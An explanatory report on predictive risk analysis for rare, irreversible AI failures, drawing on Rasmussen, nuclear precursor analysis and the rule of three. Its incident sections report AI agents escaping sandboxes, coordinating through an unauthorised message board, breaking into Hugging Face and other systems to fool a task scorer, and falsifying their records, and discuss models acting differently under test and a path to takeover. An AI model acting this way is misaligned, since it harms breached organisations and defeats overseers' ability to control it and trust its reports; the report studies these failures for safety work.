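# Preventing rare, irreversible AI failures without an incident record: predictive risk analysis and its limits

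## Feedback and feedforward control of risk

Predictive risk analysis uses a model of a system to work out which accidents are possible and how likely they are, before any of them has happened. Engineers developed it for installations such as nuclear power plants, where they could not wait to learn from a full-scale accident because even one would be unacceptable. It matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some of the harms people fear from them would be very rare and permanent.

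Most safety work relies on feedback. After something breaks, investigators find out why, and engineers change the design. This has worked very well for small and medium-sized accidents, but it can't start until there has been a failure, which is too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not it has ever caused any. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, write to its customer database. That permission is a hazard from the first day, even if nothing goes wrong for a year. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks its limits, such as the agent deleting the customer records. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the agent sending the delete command while the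 database happens to be offline.

If an AI system deletes a company's records, the failure is recoverable as long as last night's backup exists. The company restores the data, loses a day's work and revokes the system's permission to delete records. A failure is irreversible when nothing learned from it can undo its harm. For example, a model might give a group the one step it lacked for making a contagious pathogen, which the group then releases. Investigators might find out which safeguard failed, and the developer might repair it within a week, but the repair would not bring back the people who died.

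People can learn from accidents even when the harm is irreversible. Studying road deaths still makes roads safer, because the harm from one crash is small compared with the number of later journeys that benefit from what was learned. Learning from accidents is no longer an acceptable way to control risk when a single failure would be so large that even one is too many.

### Two ways to correct a system

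Feedback control corrects a system after observing that its output has gone wrong, while feedforward control uses a model to predict what will go wrong and corrects it in advance. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2012), in *Safety management*, describe a closed-loop (feedback) controller as one that compares the actual state with an agreed target and calculates its correction from the difference. Their open-loop controller makes no comparison and applies a response that somebody chose beforehand from a model of cause and consequence. Its drawback is that somebody must have worked out a response for every situation that may occur. Feedforward control is open-loop in this sense, but it also responds to a particular predicted disturbance.

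The error that each method leaves can be calculated for a simple system whose output should be zero. A disturbance *d* = 10 acts on the system and a controller adds a correction *u*, so the output is *y* = *d* + *u*.

A feedback controller measures the output *y* and applies a correction proportional to its error. If a disturbance adds 10 to an output that should be zero, a controller with a gain of 9 applies the correction *u* = −9*y*. Then *y* = 10 − 9*y*, and the output settles at 10/(1+9) = 1. This removes nine tenths of the disturbance's effect without requiring advance information about its source or size. But the correction of −9 depends on the remaining error of 1, so no finite gain can remove the error completely. A gain of 99 would still leave 0.1. A controller that adds up the error over time can bring a constant error down to zero, but it too can respond only after an error has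 occurred.

A feedforward controller starts from a predicted disturbance *p* and applies *u* = −*p* before the output has moved. The output is then *d* − *p*, the model's error. For a disturbance of 10, a prediction that is 5% too low gives *p* = 9.5 and an output of 0.5, which is smaller than the output under feedback. If the model omits the disturbance entirely, *p* is 0, the controller does nothing, and the output is the full 10. An engineer can also combine the two controllers, with *u* = −*p* − 9*y*, which reduces the output to a tenth of the model's error.

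| Controller | Output if the prediction is 5% too low | Output if the disturbance is not in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, gain 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedforward | 0.5 | 10 |
| Both together | 0.05 | 1 |

The table makes feedback look better than it is, because it shows only where the output settles. Measuring and responding take time, and until the response arrives the output stands at 10 (or, with both controllers, at whatever the model missed). A system that can tolerate 10 briefly is unharmed by the delay, but one that is destroyed by anything above 5 never reaches the final value of 1. Preventing an irreversible failure therefore depends almost entirely on *d* − *p*, the part of the disturbance that the model missed.

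*Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) draws the same contrast by comparing an artillery shell with a homing missile. The gunner has to calculate the shell's whole trajectory beforehand, allowing for wind, rain and the target's movement, and any change after firing makes the shell miss. The missile tracks its target and keeps adjusting its course. Its operators need to know its range, speed and manoeuvrability, but they can ignore disturbances that stay within those limits. The missile can go off course many times and still hit because it can correct each error, but an irreversible failure cannot be corrected after it happens.

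Rasmussen's best-known paper refers to open and closed loops. The word "feedforward" appears earlier, in the proceedings of a 1988 World Bank workshop. There Rasmussen and Batstone (1989), in *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, pair feedforward with "pro-active" and feedback with "re-active" measures, and connect both with predictive risk analysis. Another contribution to the workshop, by Wreathall, has feedforward control in its title. By 2000 Rasmussen and Svedung were using "proactive" differently, for a closed feedback loop that measures the present level of safety against a stated target instead of responding to past accidents.

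Feedforward control relies on a model of how accidents happen, which has to come from experience or analysis. Rasmussen and Batstone illustrate the difference with chess. An expert anticipates the next moves from a large stock of remembered games, while a chess program calculates them from the rules. The crew of an aircraft carrier can acquire something like the expert's knowledge because they face the dangers of the flight deck every day. Staff at a plant with many layers of protection cannot learn this way, because the mechanisms of the worst accident never operate in normal running. They have to anticipate it as the program does, using an analytical understanding of how accidents happen.

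### Rasmussen's three strategies

The best-known paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), sorts hazards by how often accidents happen and how much loss each one causes. It finds that a different way of managing risk has developed for each category.

The empirical strategy deals with frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work. The hazards are many and loosely connected. Safety managers can measure safety directly by counting injuries that lead to lost working time, and they use statistical studies to identify which causes to remove. The evolutionary strategy deals with accidents of medium size and frequency, such as hotel fires, aircraft accidents and train collisions. The hazard is reasonably well defined, and designers improve their systems in response to the latest major accident. Both strategies are forms of feedback control in which accidents are the measured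 output.

The analytical strategy is for accidents so damaging that the acceptable interval between them is longer than any useful record. Rasmussen's example is nuclear power, where designers have to rely on models to predict how an accident would unfold and how probable it is. The industry developed probabilistic risk assessment for this purpose. It calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it.

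He draws the accepted frequency of accidents against their size as a straight line falling at 45 degrees on logarithmic axes. Taken literally, this means that a society that accepts a certain loss once a year will accept a loss ten times as large once in ten years. The line is a sketch, but it implies that the larger the accidents are, the less evidence an acceptable number of them can supply.

Speed, as well as size, is a reason to leave the evolutionary strategy behind. Rasmussen and Svedung point to the chemical industry, where processes go from conception to large-scale use so quickly that designers cannot wait for accidents to guide them. Rule-making takes longer still, and Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed prescriptions. With a delay that long, a technology may already be out of use by the time feedback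 leads to a correction.

The analytical strategy suits only some hazards. Rasmussen insists that every workplace contains several hazards and so needs several strategies. An AI developer can count factual mistakes and reduce them statistically, redesign an agent's permissions after a bad deletion, and keep predictive analysis for failures that would be unacceptable even once.

### What the analytical strategy requires

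The analytical strategy works only for systems with a well-defined hazard, such as a large store of energy or a tank of toxic material. Rasmussen contrasts these with a construction site, where the mixture of dangers keeps changing.

The system must also be stable and tightly coupled, meaning that its structure determines how one event leads to another. In a process plant, the pipes, vessels and valves limit the paths an accident can take, so designers can place barriers along those paths to stop the sequence after it has begun. Where the path depends on the circumstances of the day, as when a car ferry capsizes, there is nowhere to put such barriers, so protection depends on removing the causes that would start the accident.

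Then the defences must be independent, and it must be possible to check in operation how often each one fails. Suppose society will accept one full-scale accident per million occasions on which the defences are needed, and that each defence fails on one occasion in 100. If three defences are independent, they will all fail together on one occasion in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). No one could confirm that figure by waiting for accidents, but a few hundred tests of each defence will show whether one in 100 is roughly right. So the analytical strategy still uses experience, but according to Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the data come from individual, simple faults and errors, which the model then combines.

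That multiplication depends heavily on the defences failing independently. If a flood cuts the power to all three on one of every 1,000 occasions, the accident rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated rate. Testing the defences one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in the journal version of *Safety management*, recommend building the defences differently from one another and keeping them apart to make such failures less likely. They add that nobody can completely rule out an unknown one.

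An analyst can state conditions that are necessary for safety, but hardly ever conditions that are sufficient, because a critic can always suggest an unknown sequence of events that ends in an accident. Nuclear designers reduce this problem by choosing a limited set of severe events and showing that the plant can withstand each one. Each chosen event represents a region of possible events, and if every other event in that region is milder, a finite analysis covers the whole region. This answers the objection that a model can only contain what somebody thought of, but only if the analyst can tell which events are milder, and it doesn't cover regions that nobody has identified.

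### Assumptions as the thing to monitor

A predicted risk figure holds only under the assumptions used to calculate it. Rasmussen calls a risk analysis "only a theoretical construct" that connects a number to a model of the plant and a set of assumptions about how people will run and maintain it. He concludes that once a regulator has accepted a plant based on that number, the model and its assumptions become the specification for running the plant, and the operators have to monitor them for as long as the plant exists.

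Suppose the analysis assumed that a relief valve fails once in 100 demands, but the plant's own tests show one failure in 20. Any accident sequence that involves the valve failing is then five times as likely as the regulator believed. The staff learn this before any leak or accident, in time to replace the valve.

Prediction supplies the defences in advance, and the operators then use feedback to correct the assumptions behind the prediction, where an error still does little harm. At the World Bank workshop, the psychologist James Reason proposed something similar, "pathogen audits" that search for dormant faults. Rasmussen and Batstone interpret these audits as a corrective feedback path for the safety conditions laid down in the design. These searches are necessary because a plant with several barriers shows no outward change when one of them fails, so its defences can decay unnoticed.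 Monitoring also makes the analysis easier. Before a plant opens, the analyst must guess how its staff will perform. Afterwards, Rasmussen notes, the operators can record how they do perform and feed the data into a "live" risk analysis.

Rasmussen came to trust this half of the scheme more than foresight itself. Rasmussen and Svedung hold that most serious accidents came from running a system outside the limits its designers had set, so the first step is to keep operation inside those limits, before trying to predict exotic causes. This argument is persuasive for a plant with a known safe region, but it helps less where no one has yet worked out what the safe region is.

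Monitoring misses assumptions that nobody wrote down. Rasmussen described hazard identification as still an art that depended on the analyst's experience and creativity, which made it hard to write the assumptions down explicitly. Operators must also be able to measure what they are supposed to watch. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," Rasmussen writes, and Wahlström and Rollenhagen accordingly count observability, the ability to determine a system's state from its measurable outputs, among the necessary conditions of successful control.

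### The conditions in doubt for frontier models

Each of these conditions turns into a question that evidence about frontier models has to answer, and none of them has an obvious answer.

Feedforward control of risk requires listing the hazards in advance. A reactor core is one hazard in one place, whereas a general-purpose AI model answers questions on almost any subject and can operate software, so its hazards include help with weapons, break-ins on computer networks, and actions that its operators never asked for. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, and feedforward control makes no correction for a hazard missing from it.

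Stability is more plainly a problem. A power plant runs for decades on much the same design, while AI developers release new models within months and keep changing the tools and permissions of the old ones. A measured failure rate may therefore describe a system that is no longer in use a few months later. The route from a model's output to harm can also differ every time, because it passes through users, other programs and institutions rather than anything fixed like pipework. By Rasmussen's reasoning, most uses of AI are therefore closer to the ferry than to the reactor, and protection would have to prevent the dangerous output or action itself. An agent confined to a sealed test machine may be an exception, because it has few ways out and engineers can guard each of them.

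A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to screen its answers, and use a third to watch for suspicious actions. Multiplying the three failure rates to estimate the chance that all three fail is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that an input that defeats one safeguard is no more likely than any other input to defeat the rest. Independence is doubtful because models trained on similar data by similar methods may well fail on the same inputs.

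The remaining option is to check each safeguard in operation. Developers can count how many known harmful requests get past a filter, but the result is an average over the sample, and a person looking for a gap does not pick requests at random. Once he finds a request that works, he can reuse it, so for him the filter's failure rate is close to 100%, whatever the average was. Checking the model itself raises a problem of observability. A relief valve behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. If a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two, its test results do not reveal its failure rate in real use, and operators cannot rely on them for feedback.

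## What incidents and near misses can teach

A large accident usually requires several things to go wrong together, and some of them may go wrong separately long before. Engineers use the term "precursor" for an event or condition that forms part of the path to a larger accident. Aviation, health care and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how these fields use the reports to investigate single cases and to look for patterns. Such reports can provide some feedback about an accident that has not happened yet, if analysts can work out how close each event came to that accident.

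### Scoring an event by what it might have become

The nuclear industry has a method for learning from near misses. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed an early study of reactor risk recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors as they appeared. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency set up a programme to do this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core.

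The programme scores an event by the probability that it would have led to core damage. To calculate this, analysts take a risk model of the plant and set the probability of failure to 1 for everything that actually failed. Equipment that still worked keeps its ordinary probability of failure.

On 9 June 1985 the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio shut down from 90% power with one main feedwater pump stopped and the other unavailable. Those pumps send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. The operators then mistakenly cut off the emergency supply as well, and a relief valve failed to close properly. They closed a second valve behind it, restored the emergency water supply and lowered the pressure with another pump. The core was unharmed, but the NRC gives the event a score of one in 100, ten times its threshold for a "significant" precursor.

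The real model contains many possible sequences, but a simplified one with invented numbers shows how such a score is calculated. The plant has lost both water supplies, so each loss has a probability of 1. Suppose the operators would fail to restore the emergency supply in one such case in ten, and the last means of cooling would then fail one time in ten. The score is 1 × 1 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. Before the incident, the model would have multiplied this 1/100 by the chance of losing both supplies. If that chance was one in 1,000 per year, the probability of core damage by this route was one in 100,000 per year.

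When a safety device is out of order but nothing else goes wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas plant failed to open from its control-room switch. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) puts the increase at three in a million, above the threshold of one in a million that the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets for such faults. The agency includes events that score one in 1,000 or more in its reports to Congress.

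American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 of them at the first screening and studied the other 24. They identified ten precursors that year, including one from an inspection without any event report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) also covers the 74 precursors from a ten-year period and attributes about 65% of their total risk to just two. On average, each of those two carries about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72, a difference that a simple count of events would miss.

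### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

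According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on a shared software service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents were using what they learned there to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the board and the internet access at about that time.

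On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The activity continued until it knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It repaired the flaws it had found, which also cleared the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of the repair did not know what the board was or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June.

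A day after the restart, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

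On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI received an alert about agents that had been carrying out an intrusion in its own network, unrelated to the one at Hugging Face. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

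It also let three outsiders spend six days at its offices. Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

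Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete with the flaw they had to exploit. They quickly worked out the correct answers by a shortcut, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. OpenAI's figures fit this account. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

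Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she began the investigation thinking the agents wanted to steal the answer keys. A developer who believed that would have locked the answers away and left the impossible tasks in place. Correcting this mistake took about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

The investigation has weaknesses that limit how far its details can be trusted. It dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July, so it left out the earlier events in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted in the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis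 but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may well have been rare, but its parts were not. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as a record of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Someone doing a precursor analysis on 27 June would have taken the message board and the agents' control of the service as given, and asked how likely a break-in at another company had become.

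Afterwards OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one. It says the monitoring it had in August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI already knew what had happened and had made its monitors better at recognising that behaviour, so they might do worse on a different kind of failure.

### Eighty-four days

Like OpenAI, Anthropic made a disclosure, saying on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By October, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* was reporting that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. The total does not separate trivial intrusions from serious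 ones, or one company's from another's.

One of the Australian cases shows how slowly such evidence can arrive. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, 44 to 74 of those days had passed before anyone there knew, and passing the news on took the remaining 10 to 40. So most of the delay probably came before discovery, and a faster reporting procedure would not have shortened that part. The attack on Hugging Face began 23 days after the access to the portal, before OpenAI knew about it.

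The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Delays like the one in the Medicare case make waiting more harmful.

### Databases and reporting duties

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely largely on published news. They are useful for harms that people notice, such as fraud with faked voices or a crash involving a self-driving car. A near miss inside a laboratory rarely makes the news, so these collections are most likely to lack the events that a precursor analyst would most want.

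METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, and grades each by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The grade resembles a precursor score because it measures how far the incident was from a worse outcome, but it is a rank rather than a probability.

The catalogue also shows how much a count depends on who discloses incidents. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the most interesting. The sevenfold difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's published cases may reflect how much each company disclosed rather than how often its models misbehave. METR warns that it cannot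 rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

Legislators have begun to require incident reports, so the record no longer depends entirely on voluntary reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, the EU AI Act requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
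|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; the accompanying code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
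| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Most of these categories apply only if someone has already been hurt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the breach of Hugging Face caused neither. The breach might still qualify under the clause on deception, since some agents practised falsifying their own records, but lawyers could argue over whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The notes agents left for one another in May would almost certainly not have qualified under any of the three laws.

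The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. That was faster than any of these laws requires, but more than seven weeks after its staff had first seen the message board. The public will also see little of what developers report in California, because the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary. An engineer at a rival company would learn that something had happened, but perhaps not enough to check for the same fault.

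According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to have outsiders lead systematic investigations of serious agent incidents. These investigations would produce the kind of detail that changed Cotra's mind about the agents' motive. A short official notification probably wouldn't include that detail.

### Where the record misleads

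Suppose two developers each report ten incidents in a year, but one ran its agents for 1,000 hours and the other for a million. The first has an incident rate 1,000 times higher, but outsiders can't tell unless both publish their hours. The NRC can calculate rates because it knows how many reactors are running, whereas AI developers usually treat their agents' total hours of use as a trade secret. Better monitoring also distorts the count, because a company that starts looking for misbehaviour will find more of it and appear to be getting worse.

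The Hugging Face investigation is a partial exception. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them joined the message board, a share between about 1% and 12%. But those agents ran with reduced safeguards on unusually hard tasks. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The rate from the July tests therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, nor the lower rate to the next round of tests.

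The NRC could review ten years of events and report that no new ways for components to fail had appeared. By contrast, OpenAI stopped using the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack ended, so that model will never have a longer record. The behaviour of AI agents also changes. Cotra recalls that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers, whereas in July more than 1,000 agents worked together for days. Even a careful count of the earlier cases would have given no rate for an event like the one in July.

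Safety managers have long hoped to learn about large accidents from small ones. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, claimed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many companies took this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, to mean that fewer cuts and falls would bring fewer deaths. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele reply that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records have not survived, and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people in 2005, supports the critics. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe, although that rate indicates very little about the condition of equipment such as a distillation tower.

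Heinrich was comparing accidents of the same kind, so his claim was narrower than the common reading of it. The narrower claim still has some use for AI. A model's factual mistakes are little evidence of whether it will break into another company. Cheating on tests is more relevant, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were cheating on a test. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded them. A small failure is evidence about a large one when both arise in the same way, and someone has to establish that they do.

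Near misses can also lead people to take more risks. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply succeeded, and much lower when it failed. In another experiment, people in charge of a simulated Mars rover were more willing to drive through dangerous weather after hearing that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people become more careful if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they see it as a disaster that the system avoided.

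OpenAI's reports do not describe what the on-call staff were thinking at the time of the 27 June decision. A month of unauthorised messages and internet access had done no obvious damage, which may have influenced the decision in this way, but the staff may also simply have lacked information that another team had. The experiments are still a reason to write down in advance what will stop a run, before a series of lucky escapes makes stopping seem unnecessary.

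For some hazards there may be no near misses to learn from. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there have been no major AI-assisted biological or chemical attacks, and that these risks are more uncertain than cyber risks because there is less open research on them. He mentions an attack in India in which models were consulted about poisons such as ricin. But a model's answer to a virology question may look the same in the logs whether a student or an attacker asked it. An attacker who then works in private could go unnoticed until the outbreak.

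Incident records can also miss failures that agents conceal. None of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, but an agent that succeeded would probably not be in the catalogue. In July, agents learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had hidden it better. Cotra fears that later groups of agents will conceal their actions well enough that there will be no equally clear warning.

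The most basic difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the NRC's plant models. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal judgement of how far along the path to takeover the incident is, not a 50% probability of takeover. On her account, agents would still have to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, keep it running, draw newer models into it and wait while the company and then governments came to depend on them. A precursor score would need a probability for each of those steps, and nobody has estimates that others would accept.

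### Checking predictions against near misses

These objections are serious when an incident record is used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but much weaker when it is used to find mistakes in a prediction. The NRC uses many of its events to find such mistakes. One purpose of its programme is to correct the plant models, for example where they omit a common-cause failure.

Suppose a developer assumes that an agent escapes its sandbox once in a million runs. The chance of seeing even one escape in 30,000 runs would then be about 3%, so one escape, even a harmless one, would be a strong reason to doubt the figure. Seeing no escapes would be much weaker evidence that the figure is right. If the true rate were one in 100,000, ten times worse than assumed, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing no escapes in 30,000 runs.

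Developers can also provoke failures on purpose, but only under conditions they have thought of. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident and believed the agents inside it were isolated from one another. The note of 12 May showed that they were not, 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

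## What theory says can be learned without a failure

A system that has never failed still provides evidence about its failure rate, because a high rate would probably have produced a failure by now. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms improve with experience, have worked on the harder problem of how an agent can learn to act without making certain mistakes even once.

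### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every run, independently of other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Observing 300 such runs therefore rules out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

The same calculation works for any large number of runs, *n*. After *n* runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that can't be ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

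This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. After 100 operations of a new kind without a serious complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 tests of this length would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/*n*. To calculate that probability, an analyst also has to specify how likely different failure rates were before the test.

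If a developer runs an AI model a million times without seeing a dangerous output, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to three per million runs. At that upper limit, a model that customers run a billion times a day would produce 3,000 dangerous outputs a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take three billion clean runs, with every output checked.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09/100 million)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

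If one death occurred during the test, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles, because the 95% bound after a single failure is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Measuring the rate is harder than bounding it. An estimate within 20% of the true rate takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other testing methods, and for AI models some methods do better than plain sampling.

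### What counts as a run

The rule of three applies to independent runs, and a million runs may include far fewer independent ones. Suppose the developer wrote 1,000 prompts and ran each one 1,000 times. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested 1,000 cases rather than a million, and up to three in every 1,000 customer prompts could still be dangerous.

The system and its use also have to stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock. Strigini finds their conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, but points out that they assume "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly, a software update therefore resets the count of failure-free runs to zero. A developer who wants to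 carry the old runs over to the new version needs evidence from outside those runs that the update was too small to matter. The same is true when customers start using a model for something the tests did not include.

### Proving very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit runs for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

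A conventional program is either right or wrong about a given input, and its failures look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Software does not wear out, so engineers can fix a bug for good. They have hoped to shorten testing by recording how quickly the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after six bugs were removed. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability only once 23 bugs were gone. The 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

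Butler and Finelli found one exception. The number of inputs is what matters, so a short test can cover many years of use if the system receives few inputs in use and answers each one quickly in the test. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This doesn't help with an AI model that answers a billion queries a day, but it might help with one that somebody consults once a month about an important decision. The tester would still have to determine whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing it. An expert could need an afternoon to check the answer to a question about virology.

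Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. As with Rasmussen's independent defences, engineers would then only have to test each version separately.

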